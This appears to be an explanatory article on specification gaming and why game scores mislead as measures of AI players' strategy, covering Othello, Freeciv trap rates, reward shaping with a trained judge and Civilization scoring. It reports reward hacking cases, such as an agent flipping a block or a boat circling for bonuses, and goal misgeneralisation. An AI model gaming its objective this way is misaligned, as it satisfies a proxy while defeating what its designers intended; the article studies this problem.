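# Specification gaming and the weakness of game scores as measures of strategic quality in AI players

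## Scores, victory and what counts as good strategy

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies the literal objective its designers set without achieving what they intended. Many of the best-known cases come from games. Games provide numbers, such as points, wins and ratings, that developers use both to train AI players and to rank them. A high number does not always reflect good strategic play.

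A small invented game shows how the two can differ. Two players take five turns each, moving at the same time and in full view of each other. Each starts with one workshop and no points. On each turn, a player either sells, which earns one point for every workshop owned, or builds, which adds a workshop and earns no points. Between the second and third turns there is a one-in-ten chance of a flood, which leaves each player with one workshop. Whoever has more points after the fifth turn wins.

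Suppose one player, the Seller, sells on every turn. The other, the Builder, builds twice and then sells, but after a flood builds once more before selling. After two turns the Seller leads by 2 points to 0 but will lose unless the flood comes. Three more sales bring the Seller to 5 points, while the Builder's three workshops earn 3 points a turn, so the Builder finishes with 9. Even if the Seller changed plan after the second turn, it could finish with at most 6.

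The running score is the points total displayed during play. The terminal outcome is the result at the end of the game, which is a win, a loss or a draw in this game and a rank or a final score in others. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that a player uses to choose actions, and "sell on every turn" is a very simple one. A scoreboard trap is a pair of positions in which the one with the higher running score leads to the worse terminal outcome, as with the two players' positions after the second turn.

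The number that the running score fails to track here is position value, the expected terminal outcome if play continues under stated policies for all players. Let Z be the terminal outcome (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), s the position, and π₁ and π₂ the two players' policies. Then

V(s) = E[ Z | s, π₁, π₂ ].

Just before the flood is decided, the Seller's 2–0 lead is worth 0.1 to the Seller, because only a flood can keep the Seller from losing. With one workshop and three turns left, the Builder can reach at most 4 points. The value of a lead is defined relative to the players' policies, so the same 2–0 lead is worth 1 against an opponent who never stops building and therefore ends with nothing.

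In larger games, researchers can only estimate this expectation. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, did so for Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game that computes a running score from citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. They saved a position, had the game's built-in computer players finish the game from there several times, and averaged the final scores. This average estimates the position's value under the built-in players' policies, and a stronger player might score higher with the same empire.

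### Training on a number and ranking by it

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its policy so as to collect more reward over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, defines the total from step t onward as the return,

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T,

where T is the last step of the game. Everything the designer wants has to be in those R's. For chess the chapter recommends +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and it warns against paying the agent for captures, since the agent might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of the game.

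Competitions, leaderboards and research papers also use numbers from games to compare players after training. The number used in training can differ from the number reported. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven video games with very different score scales, so it counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This meant the agent could not tell a large prize from a small one. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards in this way but reports the raw game score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates the two numbers on purpose. Its agents learn from a visible reward, and the researchers judge them by a performance function that the agents never observe.

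A flawed score does different damage in training an agent than in ranking players. A developer might save time by stopping every practice game after the second turn and rewarding the agent for the points it has by then. Opening with two builds earns nothing in that time, so the agent learns never to do it, and it will lose nine games in ten to the Builder. The flaw has become part of how the agent plays, and repairing it means training the agent again. A tournament organiser who ranks players by their points after two turns wrongly puts the Builder last. But the Builder plays as well as before, and anyone who kept the records can rank the players again by who won.

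This separation holds only while nobody acts on the ranking. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, note that developers design an AI player to optimise whatever measure a competition sets. They also warn that a field which publishes only improvements on some benchmark will overfit to it. Selection by researchers is slower than training, but it also favours players fitted to the measure.

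### Three senses of strategic quality

Strategic quality is how well a player's decisions serve the aim of the game, given what the player could know. It covers success against given opponents, robustness against any opponent, and the soundness of the decisions themselves. A third policy for the invented game, the Hedger, helps to distinguish these. It sells twice, builds once and sells twice more, scoring 6 points with or without a flood. The table shows each policy's average result, counting a draw as half a win.

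| Policy | Against the Seller | Against the Hedger | Against the Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hedger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Builder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In a tournament full of Sellers, the Hedger is the best player of the three, with a perfect record. Average final outcomes, win rates and ratings measure this kind of success, which is success at the game's stated aim against given opponents. A rating, such as Elo, is a single number for playing strength inferred from results against other players. All three measures depend on the opponents and the stated aim. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had language models play one another at games, told them to win as many chips as possible, and ranked them by average margin. Ranking the same models by how often they won gave a noticeably different order, with a rank correlation of 0.77, because some models won often but by small margins.

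Robustness is how well a policy does against opponents it has not yet met. No opponent can average more than 0.5 against the Builder. Without a flood, the maximum score is 9 points, and only the Builder's opening reaches it, so any other opening loses unless there is a flood. An opponent who copies the Builder's opening can only draw, because after a flood neither player can score more than 4 points, and the Builder also scores 4. But an opponent who builds on the first turn and sells on the second can average 0.95 against the Hedger, winning 8–6 in a dry year and drawing 6–6 after a flood.

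The number for this sense is exploitability: how much a policy can lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a study of an AI player for the seven-player board game Diplomacy, defines it for a set of policies π, one for each of N players, as

e(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ* of vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π) ],

where vᵢ is player i's expected result and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies. In words, it is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply while the others stay as they are. Two Builders facing each other have an exploitability of 0. For two Hedgers it is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

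Finding the best reply to a player's strategy in a large game is hard, so researchers approximate it. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on the video game StarCraft II, uses a player's worst result against any one of a fixed set of reference opponents. A more thorough method is to train an attacker against the player. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, used this method in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game built for AI competitions. His agent, which searches ahead before each move, was about level with the reigning champion, ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. He then trained a separate attacker against each agent. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching agent. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, since the searching agent knew its opponent's deck during the attacks but not in the head-to-head games. Still, agents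 with an even head-to-head record can differ greatly in robustness. Both attack figures are lower bounds, because a better attacker might exist.

Low exploitability does not prove skill either. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that a group of Diplomacy agents could play pre-arranged moves and unite against any player who deviated. Such agents would be hard to exploit but might still play badly.

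Whether a choice is sound does not depend on its outcome. When the flood comes, the Builder is left with one workshop, builds a second, sells twice and loses 4–5 to the Seller. Opening with two builds was still right for a player who does not know the opponent's plans, because no other opening guarantees an even chance. A player who knows that the opponent always sells should play the Hedger's way instead. The right decision depends on what the player knows, and the final result shows neither that nor whether luck decided the game.

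Measuring soundness therefore requires a standard for individual decisions. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three language models play five small games with hidden information, including simplified forms of poker. They scored every decision on properties drawn from decision and game theory, several of them against a computed near-optimal strategy. They did this because a win rate does not show individual choices, and a player who cannot see the opponent's cards may choose badly and still win fairly often.

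*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares a small language model before and after reinforcement learning, in full board games where an illegal or unreadable move forfeits the game. The trained model has an Elo rating of 1525 and the untrained model 1287, but much of this gap reflects the ability to produce a legal move at all. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games, while the trained model forfeited none of its 154. The share of moves that match perfect play is a better measure of soundness, and it was 77% for the trained model in completed games. The untrained model finished too few games to provide a comparable figure.

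### Proxies and specification gaming

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or rewards in place of the one they want. The running score is a proxy for winning. A win rate against a few familiar opponents is often used as a proxy for robustness, and a single win as a proxy for sound decisions.

The term specification gaming spread through a list of examples that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published in April 2018. She merged several collections into one table of about 30 cases and invited readers to send more. She acknowledged that the category was somewhat vague, but she meant it to cover clear hacks and not solutions that were merely poor. The list had roughly 60 entries by the time *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) set out DeepMind's account of the problem. In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego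 block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the block upside down. In another, a boat-racing agent circled endlessly to hit bonus targets instead of finishing the race. When the literal objective is a training reward, researchers also call specification gaming "reward hacking".

Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues argue that if a game serves only to test a learning algorithm, an agent that finds a loophole has passed the test, since it found a way to maximise the objective it was given. The loophole becomes a problem when the designer wants the intended task done, such as stacking blocks. Strange behaviour is not a reliable sign of gaming. Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, astonished experts and helped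 to win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions as turning a block over instead of stacking it, and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

An agent can learn a goal its designers did not intend even when its training reward is correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022). The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the unintended goal. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent exploits a poorly chosen reward.

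The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, usually quoted in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. In chess, being ahead in pieces correlates with winning among people who capture pieces in order to win, but that correlation can break down when an agent is rewarded for the captures themselves. As an adage, the law doesn't specify how badly a measure will fail or under what conditions, and researchers have since tried to answer those questions through formal work on proxies.

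### Why developers use scores anyway

Scores take almost no computation, and a game engine applies the same scoring rules to every player, so two laboratories can compare results without relying on subjective judgment. Volz and Naujoks reviewed the competitions at a 2019 conference on games research and found that most evaluated entrants by in-game score. Game studios care a good deal about qualities such as whether a computer opponent behaves believably, but these are hard to measure automatically, and large experiments need automatic measurement.

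The same reasoning has brought games back as a test for language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced the Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025, argues that models may have memorised the answers to fixed benchmarks and that ratings by human judges are subjective, while games give "a clear, unambiguous signal of success". Opponents also get harder to beat as models improve. The platform ranks models by playing every pair against each other more than a hundred times, which removes much of the luck. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports Elo ratings for chess and the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation.

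A running score is attractive for training mainly because it gives frequent feedback. A win or loss comes only once per game, and the agent must then work out which of its many decisions contributed to the result. In the full Freeciv games that Liu and colleagues used, the final score comes only after 120 turns, but a running score is available throughout.

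## When the player who is ahead on points is in the worse position

A running score counts what a player has already collected, while the value of a position also depends on what the player can still do. In many games, players have to trade one for the other.

In the game with workshops, the exchange is simple enough to calculate. Leave out the flood, and suppose a player has w workshops, with r turns to come after the current one. Building costs the w points that a sale would have earned, and it adds one point to each of the r later sales, so it pays only if r is greater than w. On the first turn a new workshop costs 1 point and returns 4. On the second it costs 2 and returns 3. On the third it would cost 3 and return 2, which is why the Builder stops there. A player who only sells after the second turn will finish with

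final points = points now + 3 × workshops.

The Seller gets 2 + 3 = 5 and the Builder gets 0 + 9 = 9, but the running score contains only the first term of each sum. With one turn left, the multiplier has fallen from 3 to 1, and after the last turn the running score is the final score. In games of this kind, the running score should become less misleading as the game goes on.

Freeciv contains the same sort of investment. Players found new cities with Settlers, and under the ruleset that Liu and colleagues used for most of their experiments, training each unit of Settlers removes two citizens from a city. Citizens count towards the score, so a player who expands gives up points now in the hope that the new city will earn more later.

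Points can also mislead when a player has invested nothing, because some gains make the position worse.

### Othello, where captured discs cost moves

Othello is a two-player board game played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player who cannot trap any discs must pass. The player with more discs at the end wins, so the current disc count looks like a natural running score.

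*A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, a report on a program called Iago, includes a game that shows how misleading the disc count can be. At a computer tournament in Santa Cruz in January 1981, Iago played Black against another program, The Moor. After 30 moves, half a normal game, The Moor led by 32 discs to 2, but it lost 51 to 13.

Iago could still turn The Moor's discs back, and The Moor had few legal moves, because every move must capture something and a player who owns nearly all the discs has little left to capture. Iago could therefore largely dictate where The Moor played next. That control helps a player win corners, where discs can never be turned over and help to protect their neighbours permanently. A player usually gains a corner only when the opponent plays on a square beside it, which nobody does willingly early in the game but a player with no other legal moves must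 do.

In the strategy book *Othello*, Rose (2005), the 2001 world champion, gives an example in which White has nine legal moves and picks the one that turns over the most discs, also nine. This increases Black's choices from seven to seventeen. After Black's reply, White has only two legal moves, and both give away a corner. Rose attributes the damage more to which discs White captured than to how many. Seven of the nine bordered empty squares, where Black could now attack them, and White had no black discs left to capture on that side of the board.

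Rose also ran an experiment with WZebra, an Othello program. He started from a common opening position, where WZebra's estimate was a White win by about 2 discs, and made Black skip its turns. As soon as it was White's turn again, the estimate fell to a White loss by about 9 discs. After White had made further free moves, Black had only one disc left, and the estimate was a White loss by about 35.

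Aiming to hold fewer discs is not a reliable rule either. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* gives a position in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39, which by that rule would strongly favor Black. But Black has only two moves, and each lets White take a corner. An earlier version of Iago weighted each disc by its square, with corners worth the most. It was competitive with other programs but lost 43–21 to Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion, who at one point made six moves in a row because Iago had no legal reply.

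Programmers eventually did better by fitting their evaluations to results. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, describes how he did this for his program Logistello. He collected about 60,000 games between computer programs and labelled every position with the result of its game. He then fitted weights β to 13 features x of a position, so that

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₃x₁₃))).

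The features were patterns of discs along the lines of the board and two measures of mobility, or how freely each side can move. They did not include the disc lead. The total number of discs on the board was used only to track the stage of the game, since the best weights change as the game proceeds.

A game's result is a poor label for its early positions, because a player can reach a winning position and still lose through later mistakes. To reduce this problem, Buro had his programs solve the last 20 moves exactly and correct obvious mistakes. He also could not rely on expert games alone, because strong players on both sides look after their corners and mobility, and these features vary too little for statistical analysis to show that they matter. By 1995 his program Logistello had won twelve of its fourteen international tournaments, and in 1997 it beat the human world champion, Takeshi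 Murakami, by six games to none.

### How common scoreboard traps are

Liu and colleagues extended this approach to eight strategy games and measured how often the visible score gets the order of two positions wrong. Let Score(s) be a player's running score in position s, and let Y(s) be the same player's average outcome when the game continues from s to the end. Two positions s⁺ and s⁻ form a trap pair when

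Score(s⁺) > Score(s⁻) and Y(s⁺) < Y(s⁻).

To estimate Y in Freeciv, they replayed saved positions on CivHarness, an open-source system they built for the purpose. For the main measurement, they averaged eight replays per position, each with its own random seed. An average of eight games is uncertain, so a small difference between two positions may be chance. They therefore kept only "decidable" pairs, whose averages differ by more than twice their pooled standard error. Averages of 40 and 46, for example, are decidable if that error is 2 points but not if it is 4. For positions with only one recorded continuation, they required a gap of at least six points.

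The two positions in a pair came from different games and were at most ten turns apart. The trap rate is the share of decidable pairs, excluding those with equal scores, that are traps. If the score were unrelated to the outcome, the rate would be 50%.

| Game | Visible number | Who finished the games | Replays per position | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | Shallow search, 10% random moves | 100 | 8% |
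| Catan | Public victory points | Simple bots that chase victory points | 48 | 14% |
| Chess | Material balance | Stockfish with skill-level noise | 20 | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points relative to the table | Random play | 100 | 18% |
| Freeciv | Running score | Built-in players | 8 | 26–27% |
| 2048 | Running score | One-move greedy play, 10% random moves | 100 | 31% |
| Go (9×9 board) | Area held | Shallow search, 10% random moves | 100 | 39% |
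| Othello | Disc lead | Two-move search with some randomness | 24 | 68% |

In seven of the eight games, the position with the higher number was usually the better one. Backgammon's race count ranked the positions correctly in 92% of decidable pairs. In Othello, the exception, always choosing the position with the smaller disc lead would have been right about two times in three. Chess and backgammon do not display a running score, so the researchers used counts that players commonly make for themselves. Freeciv has two figures, 26% under the current default rules and 27% under an older set.

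The trap rate changes a good deal during a game. Under Freeciv's default rules, 55% of pairs are traps in the opening tenth of a game but only 8% in the final tenth, as one would expect if investments take time to raise the score. In 2048 the rate drops from 73% to 19%. In chess it starts at 6%, rises to 21% by the third tenth and ends at 2%. In Go it reaches 58% just before the middle of the game. In Othello the disc lead is misleading for most of the game. The rate peaks at 72%, and a third of pairs are still traps in the last tenth.

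The score also seemed less informative in longer Freeciv games. In 60-turn games, the running score had an average correlation of 0.81 with the final score. In 80-turn games the correlation was 0.12, and the trap rate rose from 30% to 54%. Some of this decline is not specific to the score, because the average from replays also became a poorer predictor, falling from 0.98 to 0.58. Each length had only ten games, and the trend does not extend to the 120-turn games behind the main figure of 26%.

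Liu and colleagues checked whether traps come from comparing different maps. If one player had rich land and the other a slow start, the score at turn 40 would reflect the land more than the play. To control for this, Liu and colleagues took games that their agents had played during training and compared, on the same turn, pairs that began from the same save, with the same map and opponents.

| Turns | Trap rate, same start | Trap rate, different starts |
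|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 23% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 18% | 11% |
| 50–69 | 22% | 4% |
| 70–89 | 10% | 2% |
| 90–119 | 7% | 1% |

Traps still occurred when the starts matched, and from turn 30 onwards they were more common. A good start raises both the current and final scores, so when starts differ, the two scores tend to agree for reasons unrelated to the player's decisions. When the starts are the same, only the decisions and later chance affect the scores. The same-start rate is also more relevant to training, where an agent has to learn which way of playing a position works best. But this rate may be somewhat too high, because each outcome came from a single game, and bad luck after turn 60 can make a sound position look like a trap.

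### Language models as judges of positions

If the score is unreliable, a developer might ask a language model to judge positions instead. Liu and colleagues gave five frontier models and one small open model pairs of Freeciv positions, described in text, and asked which would lead to the better outcome. They presented each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one place in a list. The models were right on 77% to 82% of the pairs that were not traps, but on only 26% to 34% of the traps, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a sentence warning that the visible score can mislead raised the frontier models' accuracy on traps only to between 32% and 38%.

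The researchers then trained their own judge, CivTelescope, from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used 10,800 pairs of positions, each labelled with the one that had the higher final score. CivTelescope was right on 77.5% of traps from games outside its training data. It was also the most accurate judge on ordinary pairs, at 88%, so it had not simply learned to prefer the lower score.

A result below 50% on traps is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. Anyone who relies on the score gets every trap wrong by definition, yet in Freeciv relying on the score is right about three times in four. A fairer test is whether a judge does better overall than the score alone. If the accuracies above held for a set in which 26% of the pairs were traps, the score alone would be right on 74% of them, the best frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, on about 69%, and CivTelescope on about 85%. On that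 estimate, the frontier models did worse than the score alone, even though they were given the whole description. They were at a disadvantage to CivTelescope, which had learned from thousands of examples how games in this setting tend to end, while they had seen none.

CivTelescope still got 69% of traps right when every score was removed from the descriptions, but only 11% when nothing except the scores was left. It must therefore have been using the gold, technologies, cities and units that the full descriptions listed. The source of the training labels also mattered. Of two judges trained on the same smaller set of pairs, the one trained on labels from replays got 61% of traps right, while the one trained on a frontier model's opinions got 39%, so the second had learned most of that model's mistakes. Under Freeciv's older rules, which were not part of its training, CivTelescope's accuracy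 on traps fell to 59%. That was well above the 24% of the model it started from, but not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra's 49%.

The frontier models did better on Othello traps. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 81% of them but in only 49% of ordinary Othello pairs, as if it counted any lead in discs as a disadvantage. The other four models scored between 19% and 64% on the traps. Books and websites have explained for decades why a large disc count is dangerous, and the models may have learned this from them. Chess was harder, and four of the five models scored below 50% on its traps.

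Knowing the advice is not enough to follow it during play. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared how people and language agents learn Othello on a 6×6 board. They treated the move g that turns over the most discs as the beginner's choice, and they used a search program to give each available move a value V(s, a). A position counted as a greedy trap when

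max over a of V(s, a) − V(s, g) ≥ τ,

that is, when the beginner's choice was worse than the best move by at least a set margin τ. They then recorded how often a player avoided it by choosing something better.

Eleven people with no recent experience of the game each played at least eleven games. Their median rate of avoiding these traps rose within the first ten games. Ten of the eleven improved in positions where one move was much better than the rest, and seven improved at keeping their own options open while limiting the opponent's. This was a small group. Four language agents designed to learn from their past games played 128 games each, more than ten times as many, but they improved for short stretches and then slipped back. Guo and colleagues found that the agents often stored sensible principles, such as preserving mobility, and then did not apply them when choosing a move.

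### Turning the judge into a reward

CivTelescope compares two positions, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. Liu and colleagues obtained it by comparing the current position with a few reference positions from nearby turns whose final scores they already knew. Suppose the reference positions ended with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and CivTelescope gives the current position an average chance of 60% of being better than them. Its estimated value is then the score 60% of the way along the sorted list, which is 28. In symbols,

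Φ(s) = Q( (1/M) Σⱼ p(s beats rⱼ) ),

where r₁ to r_M are the reference positions, p is the judge's probability and Q reads off the score at that point in the list. During training M was 4. Every few updates, the researchers replaced the reference positions with ones from recent games, since an improving agent would otherwise beat them all and receive the same value everywhere. The method is sensitive to this choice. In one run, a reference set with a slightly wider range of scores turned a slow decline in the agent's training score into a slow improvement.

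The agent then received credit for decisions that raised Φ. For the decision at step t, the credit was

A_t = Σ_{k=t}^{T−1} λ^{k−t} [Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)] + λ^{T−t} [R − Φ(s_T)],

where R is the final score and T marks the end of the game. The first part adds up later changes in the estimated value, and the second corrects the last estimate by what actually happened. The researchers set λ to 0.9, so a change in value counts in full for the decision just before it but only about 35% for one made ten steps earlier. With λ = 1, the intermediate values would cancel out and leave R − Φ(s_t), which again makes the agent wait for the final score. Rewards of this kind, which guide an agent before the outcome arrives, are known as reward shaping, and a theorem describes when they leave the best policy unchanged.

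The whole recipe is called CivMarshmallow, after the psychological test in which children can have one marshmallow now or two if they wait.

### What agents learned from each reward

The agent was Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, playing one civilisation against three built-in players. Training started near the end of the game and moved to earlier starting points, in phases with 20, 40, 80 and finally all 120 turns left to play. Liu and colleagues compared three rewards: the final score alone, the running score, and CivTelescope's estimate. For the full game they added two mixed rewards, which began with one of the simpler rewards and switched to CivTelescope's estimate around turn 35.

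They tested every agent before and after each phase on 45 games it had not trained on, playing eight times from each starting position. The table shows how much the final score rose during each phase, averaged over three training runs, and then the finished agents' results over 120 turns.

| Reward in training | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | 120 turns left | Final score, full game | Games in which it was eliminated |
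|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| CivTelescope | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Running score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Final score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.35 | 4.0% |

CivTelescope did best in the phase with 80 turns left, which begins at turn 40, when traps are still common among games from the same start. Its agent gained 8.94 points in that phase, compared with 5.04 for the final-score agent and 0.83 for the running-score agent. It improved more than the final-score agent from 81% of the starting positions and more than the running-score agent from 96%.

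But an agent's gain in a phase depends on where it started, and each agent started from its own result in the previous phase. With 40 turns left, the CivTelescope agent had gained only about half as much as the final-score agent, which may have left it more to learn. The three runs fit this explanation. CivTelescope's gains were 7.4, 3.9 and −0.4 with 40 turns left, and 5.4, 9.9 and 11.6 with 80 turns left, so the runs that had gained least in the earlier phase improved most in the later one. One of them finished the later phase with an average score of 52.4, the lowest among the agents trained on a single reward, whose scores ranged up to 60.2. The gain of 8.94 is good evidence that CivTelescope can teach an agent something in the middle of the game, but it doesn't show that the agent was then the strongest player.

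The scoreboard did much better than its trap rate might suggest. It produced the largest gain with 20 turns left, when the running score is close to the final one. In the whole-game phase, it also produced the largest gain of the three single rewards. Early in a game, the score roughly tracks a civilisation's growth, and CivTelescope could barely rank positions then.

At the end of training, the agent rewarded with the running score averaged 23.29 points over full games. The best agent, trained with a mixture of the final score and CivTelescope, averaged 23.35. The difference is negligible because gains from the same reward varied by several points between runs. The running-score agent was also eliminated least often. The untrained model averaged 7.38, so even a reward with many traps roughly tripled its score. The best of five prompting-only methods reached 13.23. A developer who wanted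 only a high final score in Freeciv could have trained on the running score and skipped the replays and the judge.

The mixed rewards do show that CivTelescope works better as a supplement than alone. Both started the last phase from the same agents as CivTelescope alone, and both gained more than it did in all three runs, by an average of 2.4 points. The order also mattered, since an agent that used CivTelescope first and the final score later gained only 1.76 points. The mixtures gained slightly more than the running score in the last phase (5.21 and 5.15 points against 4.87), but this difference is harder to interpret because the running-score agent started from a different point.

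Liu and colleagues also measured how well each signal ranked positions from full games, using rank correlation with the final score.

| Turns | CivTelescope (two runs) | Running score (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.34, 0.36 |
| 30–49 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| 50–69 | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| 70–89 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.86, 0.87 |
| 90–109 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.92, 0.92 |

The running score ranked positions better at every stage, including the middle of the game, where CivTelescope was the better reward. Much of what counts towards the score, such as citizens and technologies, usually stays with a player until the end. CivTelescope predicted the actual number of points more accurately for most of the game, with a typical error of about 5 points in turns 30 to 49 against 12 for the running score, and it contained some information that the score lacked. The ranking correlations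 may also overstate the running score's advantage, because they mix different starts, where it does best. But the researchers argue that a reward helps in proportion to how well it ranks positions, which implies that the running score should have been the better reward in the middle of the game too. Their data do not fully explain why it wasn't.

### Limits of the measurements

The trap rates for the eight games depend on who finishes the games, so they don't rank the games by how deceptive they are. Several of the games used deliberately weak players. In Hearts they chose cards at random, and in backgammon, Go and 2048 they made one move in ten at random. The Moor's lead of 32 discs to 2 was a disaster because Iago knew how to exploit it, which a random opponent might not have done. Better players would punish some leads more severely but could also make more of an investment, so the rates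 might move in either direction.

The same applies to Freeciv, where the main measurement used built-in players at normal difficulty. A position that these players cannot turn into points may still be good for another player. The rule for decidable pairs narrows the result further because it removes close comparisons, where any judge would be most likely to err.

The outcome, Y, also differs between games. In chess and backgammon, Y is the average result of the game, so a trap means that the side with more material, or the lead in the race, is less likely to do well. In Freeciv, Y is the player's own final score, so the experiments test whether the current score predicts the final one. The agents' averages of 21 to 23 points are also averages of the final score. The study did not test whether that score is a good measure of play, so it does not show whether the agent with 23 points played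 better strategy than the agent with 21.

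## When one total hides several ways of winning

Othello has a single way to win. In Civilization, the commercial series of empire-building games on which Freeciv is modelled, a player can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy, among other routes, and the first player to complete any of them ends the game. The running score reduces all this to one weighted sum,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

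where each x counts something an empire has, such as cities or technologies, and each w is the number of points it earns.

A sum rewards breadth, but a player needs to finish only one route. Imagine a game with two routes of ten steps each, in which a player can take one step per turn. A player with six steps on each route has 12 in total and needs four more turns to win. A player with nine steps on one route and none on the other has 9 in total and wins next turn. With a steps on the first route and b on the second, the time to victory is

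turns left = min(10 − a, 10 − b).

Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Ranking nine steps on the first route above six on each requires 9w₁ > 6w₁ + 6w₂, or w₁ > 2w₂. Doing the same for nine steps on the second route requires w₂ > 2w₁. No positive weights meet both conditions, so a score that ranks an almost finished victory correctly on one route will undervalue it on the other.

### What Civilization and Freeciv count

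The *Score Victory* entry in the Civilopedia, Civilization VI's official encyclopedia, lists what earns points but not how many points each item earns. Players have worked out the values themselves, and a forum user called paxis set them out for the Gathering Storm expansion in a thread titled *[GS] Empire Score Calculation*.

The table applies those weights to two imagined empires late in a game. A civic is the cultural counterpart of a technology, and a district is a specialised area of a city. The table omits the score's points for historic milestones, on the assumption that both empires have earned the same number.

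| Component | Points each | Large empire | Points | Small empire | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 5 | 14 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Population | 1 | 150 | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Districts, besides city centres | 2 | 50 | 100 | 22 | 44 |
| Buildings, including wonders | 1 | 140 | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Technologies | 2 | 48 | 96 | 66 | 132 |
| Civics | 3 | 40 | 120 | 38 | 114 |
| Wonders | 15 | 6 | 90 | 3 | 45 |
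| Great People | 5 | 8 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Religion | 10 for founding one, 2 per foreign city that follows it | Founded, 12 cities | 34 | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **840** | | **540** |

Suppose that in five turns the small empire will finish the last space project it needs for a science victory, and nobody can stop it. It is about to win while trailing by 300 points. The score doesn't count space projects, and the small empire's lead of 18 technologies earns it only 36 points, slightly more than the large empire gets for two of its wonders.

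A technology would have to be worth about 19 points, instead of 2, to put the small empire ahead. That change would rank these two empires correctly, but it would also lower the ranking of a player who was close to a cultural victory with ordinary technology.

The score still correctly shows that the large empire is larger, and its extra cities would probably help it on most routes to victory if nobody were close to winning. Paxis considers the score a good source of information about opponents. Another player in the same thread calls it a mediocre guide to how a game is going and reports that their highest score came in a game they lost.

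Freeciv's weights are in its source code. In the file that calculates the score, Freeciv (2003) uses

S = citizens + 2 × technologies + 5 × wonders + units built / 10 + units killed / 3 + culture / 50 + spaceship.

A player can win Freeciv by sending a spaceship to another star. Only the spaceship term in the score records progress towards this victory. It depends on the number of people aboard and the chance of success, and it gives 100 points for 10,000 passengers if success is certain. But it stays at zero until the ship arrives and wins the game, so it cannot help predict the win. Ignoring units and culture, an empire with 80 citizens, 85 technologies and 4 wonders has 80 + 170 + 20 = 270 points on the turn before its ship lands, while a rival with 200 citizens, 60 technologies and 8 wonders has 360.

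The score also barely measures defence. A player earns a tenth of a point for each unit built, whether or not it survives, so an empire that has lost its army can have the same score as one that has kept it.

An earlier version of the formula gave extra points for happy citizens. According to a comment in the code, the developers removed this bonus because players could manipulate the number too easily at the end of a turn. Human players had found a way to raise the score without improving their empires. Designers of training rewards often delete terms for the same reason.

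### When the turn limit makes the score the goal

In Civilization VI, the surviving civilization with the highest score wins if nobody has won by the year 2050 or by a turn the players have chosen. The player-written Civilization Wiki describes the same rule for standard games across the series. Freeciv also ranks players by score when a game reaches its turn limit, and adds together the scores of teammates.

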